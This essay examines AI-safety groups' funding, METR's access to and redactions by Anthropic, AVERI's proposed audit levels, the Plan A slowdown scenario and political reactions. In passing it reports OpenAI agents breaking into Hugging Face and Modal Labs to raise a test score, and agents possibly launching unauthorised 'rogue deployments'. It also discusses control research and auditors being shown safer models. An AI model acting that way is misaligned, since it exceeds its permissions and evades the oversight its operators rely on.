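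I doubt the coincidence means much. METR had published the assessment behind the forecast five days before, which is enough to explain the date. Institutional investors placed orders worth about $400 billion before Anthropic set its price, and a small charity's blog post is unlikely to have influenced them. Still, the forecasters could have mentioned the overlap in a sentence, as a financial analyst would normally have to do.

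Donors most likely influence the debate by funding people who already share their beliefs, which is also the kind of influence that is hardest to object to. Tallinn thinks AI may kill everyone, so he gives money to people who think the same. He does not need to change Kokotajlo's mind, and nothing in Kokotajlo's history suggests that he could. Kokotajlo was already forecasting rapid progress in 2021, four years before the grant. But Tallinn's money can give one forecaster a staff of seven, a website and time to run war games for officials, while an equally good forecaster who expects slow progress has only the evenings to write. The public then hears more from the first than the evidence justifies. Agreement among these groups should already count for less because their founders' careers overlap, and it should count for less still when they share donors.

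Coefficient Giving gave a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan argues that if future grants depend on AI companies' share prices, outside scrutiny will grow and shrink with those prices. An accident bad enough to crash the market would then cut the investigators' funding when they had the most to investigate.

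### Grantees that criticised a donor's company

The best evidence against the charge would be a grantee that said something a donor's company disliked, and Redwood is a fair example. While partly funded by Coefficient Giving, it disputed the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. That figure reflected well on Anthropic, in which Redwood's funders had been early investors.

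In May, METR also criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys. This is weaker evidence about donors' influence, because the Audacious Project pools money from many people and METR's largest known grant did not come from an Anthropic investor. But it shows that a group can depend on Anthropic's cooperation and still criticise the company in public.

Both criticisms concern measurement. A grantee risks much less by telling Anthropic that its survey was poor than by telling it to stop training models. But Tallinn and Moskovitz both now say that Anthropic should slow down or stop, so a grantee who agreed would be pleasing its donors. It would be more awkward for an SFF-funded forecaster to conclude that AI was progressing slowly and that the danger was modest, because that would imply that Tallinn had spent $150 million on a mistake. In December 2025, soon after SFF's grant, Kokotajlo and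 Lifland moved some of their forecast dates later, which counts in their favour, although they continued to think the danger was very great.

Several donors protect a group more reliably than brave staff do. AVERI has at least eight donors and could presumably survive losing any one. The AI Futures Project has two main sources of funding and would find losing either much harder.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

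In 2025, OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to try to find out who funds its critics. It sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had questioned its plans, during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from turning into a more conventional business. The nonprofits included Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, the Midas Project, a watchdog with a tiny staff, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. None of the seven was founded by the researchers described here.

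OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they had any dealings with Musk. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's argument, but OpenAI also demanded its communications about SB 53, the California law on frontier developers, which had little to do with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home while he and his wife were having dinner.

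Little came out of this. Calvin denied that Musk was behind Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk, though he wished he did. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, which the institute announced at the time. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who had objected to part of the Right to Warn letter, criticised the company's conduct and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

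OpenAI's question was fair, and journalists often ask nonprofits the same thing. A subpoena is a bad way to ask it, because a small charity has to pay lawyers even if it has nothing to hide. Johnston later said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. The founders' groups could remove the excuse for such demands by publishing the names of their donors in advance.

### What the groups could publish

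American tax filings do not reliably show who funds these organisations. A public charity such as the AI Futures Project may remove donors' names from the public copy of its filing. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so a reader can sometimes trace a gift through the foundation's filing instead. But when the money passes through a donor-advised fund, the filing shows only the organisation that manages the account. Much of the giving from Anthropic's staff will probably go through such funds.

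A short list on each group's website would be better. It would name everyone who gave more than, say, 5 per cent of the group's income in a year, with the amount, any conditions, and whether the donor owned shares in a frontier developer. For gifts from an AI company's staff, it would show how much the company added in matching funds. The AI Futures Project's unnamed donor is the obvious first donor to disclose. Some donors have good reasons for privacy, including fear of being treated as Encode was, and a group could respect those reasons by disclosing the donor's AI holdings without the name.

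Donors could also disclose more. Moskovitz and Tuna could identify the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares and say whether it will fund groups that assess Anthropic. SFF could publish the applications it turned down and how strongly each recommender supported a grant. If it had rejected competent forecasters who expected slow progress, that would be much better evidence that shared beliefs influence its grants than anything now available.

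Disclosure would show where donors could have influenced a group's work, and comparing published reports could show whether they did. Independent readers could rate how harshly each company is treated in reports paid for by Anthropic-linked donors and in reports on the same companies by groups without such donors, with the groups' names removed. If the money softens criticism of Anthropic, the donor-funded reports should favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google DeepMind by more than the other reports do. A difference that appeared only after a group's first large grant would be stronger evidence, because the founders' long-held beliefs could not fully explain it.

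## Whether an outside group can check companies it needs access from

An organisation that takes no money from AI companies may still need their permission to see anything important. If it refuses all ties, it can study only released products and whatever the companies choose to publish. A company can let it study unreleased models and internal records, but will usually want some control over what it publishes and can decline to invite it back. The AI Futures Project works from outside, but its November forecast relied on METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. METR could make that estimate only because Anthropic had given METR staff access.

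### METR's terms

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and says it cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees either. AVERI accepts such donations. It also takes free model use from the developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). METR also uses a good deal of free model access, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew that access, donors could cover the bill, but they could not replace access to unreleased models.

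The companies' control over METR's texts varied widely during 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models, and private information on their use and monitoring | Withhold its own non-public information, but not block the report |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, September | The model, over ten business days | Review and edit METR's draft summary |
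| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information |

Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary, but METR (2026) signed off on the final wording. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. But an unused veto can still influence a text, because the writers know about it.

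In October Anthropic announced better terms. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave the six equipment and office space and let them use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic said it would require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

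METR says Anthropic had broader redaction powers in the November assessment. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR began that work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

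### The disagreement over Anthropic's risk report

The best argument for reviewing a company from inside comes from METR's review of another section of the August report, on the risks of automating AI research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that number. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets it if AI is plausibly the reason its models are improving twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.

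METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used the private report's figures for one leading indicator to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

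METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. No measurement of this kind can tell 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public statement was not clearly false. But the statement left out the company's own doubts, and nobody outside could have known that without access to the private report.

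METR had already criticised the survey of only 16 staff members behind Anthropic's February report. It also helped to test OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities. So evaluators who depend on access can still publish unwelcome findings, but they cannot make the company agree with them. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, it said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had already met it.

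### The price of good relations

METR has been unusually frank about what it gives up for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the four participating companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR had let any participant leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. An evaluator could solve this by naming the participants at the start.

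METR also admitted that it challenged redactions only when they seemed especially important, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims. It says those claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but METR did so while trying to stay on good terms with the companies it was assessing, and outsiders cannot see the borderline cases.

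Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges suspects that a similar rule would disqualify METR.

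He is right about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. His conclusion is too strong if checking a company can also mean finding and publishing something it left out, as METR did with the August report. METR has claimed less than its critics sometimes assume. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

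### AVERI's assurance levels

AVERI wants to replace private invitations with a standard system of audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would assess the whole company, including its computing hardware, its management and the AI it uses only internally, because even a well-tested model can cause harm if the company guards it badly or ignores its own rules.

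The paper's four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access for outside testing | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
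| 3 | Deeper access to all relevant systems and processes | Risks across the company, with few assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors might see a model's internal workings, training methods, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. By these definitions, METR had much more access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic than a Level 1 audit would give. But METR studied one question, while a Level 2 audit would cover the company's risks more broadly.

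Level 4 is meant to solve what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. An AI company could similarly show auditors a safer model than the one its staff use. To rule this out, auditors would need a way to prove which model is running on the company's chips. The paper recommends that governments, donors and developers pay for research on such methods.

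Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has released a new model. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Their boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, disagrees with that last feature of AVERI's plan. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and nobody has settled how to test them. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that competitors can copy safety methods that work and other scientists can tell a good evaluator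 from a lenient one. The dispute over 1.97 and 2 supports her view. But some company claims are already precise enough to audit, such as whether staff tested a model before using it internally. An auditor's yes or no on those claims would be useful even if the records stayed secret.

### Who would audit, and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, and a separate "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. AVERI would not be one of these auditors. Its planned staff of 14 could not audit the whole industry, and it would have a conflict of interest if it sold audits while helping to write the standards.

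The paper proposes mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies, but does not recommend one. METR relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Donations can support a few evaluators, but an industry-wide system that depended on them could disappear if donors lost interest.

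Enron's collapse shows what can happen when a company pays its own financial auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, though companies still pay for their own audits. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for AVERI's auditor of auditors.

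METR avoids that conflict by refusing fees, but its need for access creates a similar one. If METR is too strict, a company could withdraw its access, much as a client could have dropped Arthur Andersen. METR's position is weaker in one respect, because a listed American company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, whereas Anthropic could end outside evaluation altogether.

The consulting problem arises again with Accenture, another evaluator named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to sell Claude to large companies. Anthropic says in the announcement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, but a firm with no shares can still have a good deal to lose by offending a partner.

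An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who picks and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for some plants to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and had engineers recheck some of the readings. Results published in 2013 showed that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and that the plants then cut their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much payment alone mattered.

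AI companies could likewise pay a levy to a body that assigned auditors to them. This would work only if there were enough competent auditors and companies could not refuse the one assigned.

### Buyers, insurers, investors and the law

AVERI hopes outside pressure will make audits hard to refuse. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require them when buying AI, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want insurers involved, since an insurer that must pay for an accident has good reason to inspect the company first. Some insurers have instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI from their policies, and the paper urges governments to decide those requests quickly. Two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors.

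Insurance is better suited to ordinary accidents than to catastrophes. An insurer that sells a $1 billion policy loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit aimed at the larger risk. No insurer or large customer appears to have forced a frontier developer to accept an audit since January.

Investors had a good opportunity to ask for the evidence in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company had devoted much of its investor presentation to safety, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) ("Anthropic opens employee-like access to outside AI monitors"). This suggests that investors cared about the subject. But they ordered about $400 billion of shares soon after METR revealed how much Anthropic had redacted, so they evidently did not insist on seeing the evidence.

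The legal route has advanced further, but mostly through promises. In September, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's proposal to place such people inside the companies, but OpenAI had not announced a plan for this by mid-October. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

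The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, and the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The code's model evaluations are narrower than the company-wide audits AVERI wants.

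California's proposals for independent monitors, made in November 2026, come closer to providing what METR lacks. Their effect would depend on who appoints the monitors and who can dismiss them, because a monitor the company could replace would have the same reasons as METR to be tactful.

### The companies' objections

Companies' first objection is that auditors would see valuable secrets. Anthropic says that criminals or competitors could exploit some information relevant to its safety work. Auditors can also leak information or have it stolen. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

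AVERI replies that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR takes similar precautions. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work with unreleased models refer to them only by codename. These measures answer the objection to letting auditors in, but they don't give the public any more evidence.

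Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. At the rate AVERI budgets for its own staff, that would cost about $245,000, and Anthropic was earning that much every two minutes in August. The figure leaves out the time of Anthropic's staff and the cost of any delay, and a full company audit would take far longer. The objection is stronger for smaller developers. The paper recommends Level 2 only for the most advanced companies, but it recommends Level 1 for any developer whose models are within about a year of the best.

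The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that access achieves little without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Many of the people with that expertise work for the companies. AVERI proposes training and accrediting more auditors, but its own safeguards would make the shortage worse at first. For example, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR this year and probably understands that team's work better than almost any other outsider, but the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would prevent him from auditing Anthropic yet.

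## What the warnings have changed in politics and in the companies

Outside auditors will need the AI companies' permission until a government requires the companies to admit them. The founders therefore need to persuade politicians or voters. Since 2025 they and their former colleagues have reached a huge audience. There is less evidence that they changed many minds, and less still that any law or company decision would not exist without them.

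### The readers of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has had millions of readers, according to the introduction to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless. *AI 2027* tells a story in which racing China ends badly, but Vance still saw the race as a reason not to stop.

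Nobody appears to have traced a policy to Vance's reading of the scenario. Axios' *First look* mentions that he read it but names no decision that followed. The administration has since moved some way towards the concerns of Kokotajlo and his co-authors, but AI models also broke into real computer systems in that time, which would have worried officials who had never heard of him. The administration has not adopted the kind of binding safety rules they want. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and the agreement he signed with the companies in September largely lets them police themselves, as Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*.

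### A plan for a slower race

Critics of *AI 2027* complained that it described a disaster without explaining how to avoid one. The AI Futures Project responded in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to the project's announcement, the story has the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles to Rodriguez. The first is to buy time by forbidding the sudden burst of progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though they could keep customers' conversations private. Axios quotes him as exempting only the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. Publication would help with the third principle,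 letting other companies and countries catch up so that no single company or president controls the best AI.

The last principle is that both sides must be able to undo the deal. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much. If that happens, Kokotajlo wants the two countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal was made.

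The United States and China do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would find most existing chips in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace others through customer records. All the chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could monitor the other's activity.

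The search would find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. That gives the two countries roughly a decade to finish the job. Alexander adds that arms control treaties tend to lapse, and better chips and methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

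In the story, the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities during the 2030s. They would pause at about the level of the best human experts, keep those AIs in guarded data centres, and use them to work out how to align smarter ones. This would hardly feel like a slowdown, because by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work, and everyone would live on a share of the wealth that AI produces.

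Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion. Politics is the larger obstacle. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

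### What readers made of it

Opinions of the plan depended heavily on whether people expected superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who does not think superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects Lee's response and many others. In it, Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose the plan.

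People who shared more of the authors' premises responded more favorably. Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with everything but loved the push for openness and wide access, even though it would require OpenAI to publish most of its research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that Plan A would work as written, but hoped that attempting it would produce evidence alarming enough to make governments shut down advanced AI development. The authors had considered such a shutdown, which they called Plan S, but thought it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

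The plan's politics look weaker than its engineering. Alexander says the scenario assumes America will act wisely, while every other country has to behave believably. He thinks China might accept an enforced tie because it is losing, but the same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse, because it is winning. Kokotajlo answers that advanced AI threatens the country that owns it far more than nuclear weapons do, so the leading country would gain from restraint too. This is a good argument if a president already believes that AI could turn on its makers. Kyle Corbitt, another reader Mowshowitz quotes, thought the politics naive and could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the US government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

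Some of the criticism also came from Richard Ngo, a paid part-time consultant to the project. He had suggested changes to drafts, and the group asked him to publish the objections it had not resolved. His essay, *Selective Optimism*, appeared alongside the scenario without the group reviewing it. Ngo complained that readers cannot tell which events the group wants and which it included for realism. For example, in the story people begin to trust AI in 2039 and hand over control in 2040. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the group would too. Ngo had advised the group to remove the later dates, because most people would remember only that the plan gives AI control by 2040. Mowshowitz replies that critics would have mocked an undated scenario just as readily.

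Ngo also thought that treating a race with China as the default could help cause one. He expected AI to create so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders would become cautious anyway, and he wanted any treaty to grow out of domestic regulation. By the end of July, Kokotajlo was making a similar recommendation, telling Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In his view, Chinese progress relies largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China. This is a sensible change, since a president can start on domestic rules without waiting for Beijing.

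### Forecasters who recommend policy

A forecaster who campaigns for a slowdown has a reason to predict that danger is near, but the forecasts can still be sound. A central bank predicts inflation and also sets interest rates to control it, and economists can still compare its predictions with what happened. Readers can check the AI Futures Project's predicted dates in the same way, as long as the group keeps them separate from its wishes. The group gives its own plan at most a 20 per cent chance, which is a good sign because an ordinary campaigner would have claimed better odds.

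I am more concerned that readers will trust the plan because the forecasts did well. Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario as the work of "the best AI forecasters alive". Their record is mainly in predicting technology, while Plan A depends on American politics and Chinese diplomacy. Some of Kokotajlo's worst mistakes in his 2021 essay were about American politics, and in August the group admitted misjudging what the Chinese government would do by mid-2026. His success in predicting chatbots is little help in judging whether the Chinese government would sign.

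Kokotajlo does not claim that governments are likely to follow his advice. He told Axios that a sound plan is worth proposing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander gives a more practical defence, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready has the advantage.

### Coxon's resignation

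Publicity came two months later, when Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives in a race towards superintelligence. Many better-known people had already said much the same.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of three resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours in February 2026. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, even though Leike had led a team and Coxon was a little-known engineer who had been at Anthropic for four months. View counts don't measure the number of readers, since one person can account for several views, but the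 gap is far too wide for repeat views to explain.

It may have helped that Coxon wrote about what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm immediately. Evan Hubinger did so publicly within hours, and other Anthropic researchers followed. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives this as the reason Congress noticed Coxon after ignoring earlier defectors. His colleagues could not confirm that AI will kill everyone, but their agreement that it may is newsworthy whether or not they are right.

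Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, demanded action of some kind.

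Their leaders did much less. When Coxon posted, the House had only a few working days left before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill about data centres, and gave no sign of wanting a broader law on AI. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Even this lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

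Coxon has kept campaigning. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reports that he appeared on the national television programme *This Week* five days after the post. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited him while the council was considering a set of AI bills. Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the present path, and that this could end in extinction.

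### What an organisation adds

A post by Coxon, an unknown engineer, reached more people in a week than any of the founders' organisations had in years. But it contained no new evidence and no detailed policy, so legislators who wanted to respond had to get their proposals elsewhere.

At the New York hearing, Menin asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk" of catastrophe. Izaguirre reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know the figure and did not think it mattered whether it was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, since none of these would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". An organisation like Kokotajlo's can supply numbers for a council to question, because he has published many of his with the reasoning behind each. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that he was on the council's witness list, along with Coxon and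 the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner.

An organisation can also keep working after the public loses interest. Drafting an auditing standard or designing equipment for monitoring chips takes months, and somebody has to pay the people who do it. When he spoke to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested smaller steps for policymakers, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. Legislators could write the second proposal into a bill much more easily than they could "stop gambling with our lives".

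Yet Friedman's theory did not work especially well in September. Plan A had been available for two months, and none of the proposals Solender lists is a verified deal with China. Sanders and Casar's proposal is closer to the shutdown that Plan A rejects. A crisis seems to favour ideas that fit in one sentence, and Plan A comes with more than a dozen supplements. The plan may do better when staff have to write the details, but that had not happened by early December.

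### Other reasons for the alarm

Much of the alarm in 2026 came from the companies' own products, in addition to the warnings from the founders and Coxon. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

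A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but left open when those tools should be used. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes how many senior executives signed.

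The letter resembles Plan A, which had come out about three weeks earlier and also called for international cooperation and new monitoring technology. Some signatories had probably read the plan, but none of these reports credits the AI Futures Project with the idea, and people who build AI had a more urgent reason that week to want a way to slow it down.

Public anger over data centres had also been growing all year. Lichtenberg cites three polling organisations that found opinion turning against data centres in February and March. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. In Gallup's polling, at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre near their home. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three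 months of the year. Over the summer, two governors who had welcomed the industry, the Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict it.

People who already resent an industry are readier to believe the worst of it, which may be one reason Coxon did so much better than Sharma. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in August, after months of anger about data centres, the AI Futures Project reported that public attention to AI had not risen in the survey it was tracking. The polls also measure worries about electricity and neighbourhoods, so they do not show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind about extinction. Congress treated these concerns differently, as Johnson found time for data centres but not for superintelligence.

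Attention can also grow through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an "availability cascade". People hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it is familiar, and repeat it themselves, which makes it more familiar still. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

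In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a simple model of a related process, the information cascade. People decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time and can see earlier people's decisions, but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people accept the claim, the third should accept it even with a clue against it, because the two earlier decisions outweigh a single clue. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so the crowd grows without adding information. It ends up right only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for a majority vote of 101 people who each follow their own clue.

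The people who endorsed Coxon first, such as Hubinger and Samuel Marks, study the danger for a living and were much better informed about it than the general public. Their support is some evidence for what he wrote, but the next hundred million views add almost none.

### The industry's super PAC

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to discourage AI regulation. A super PAC is an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future announced more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

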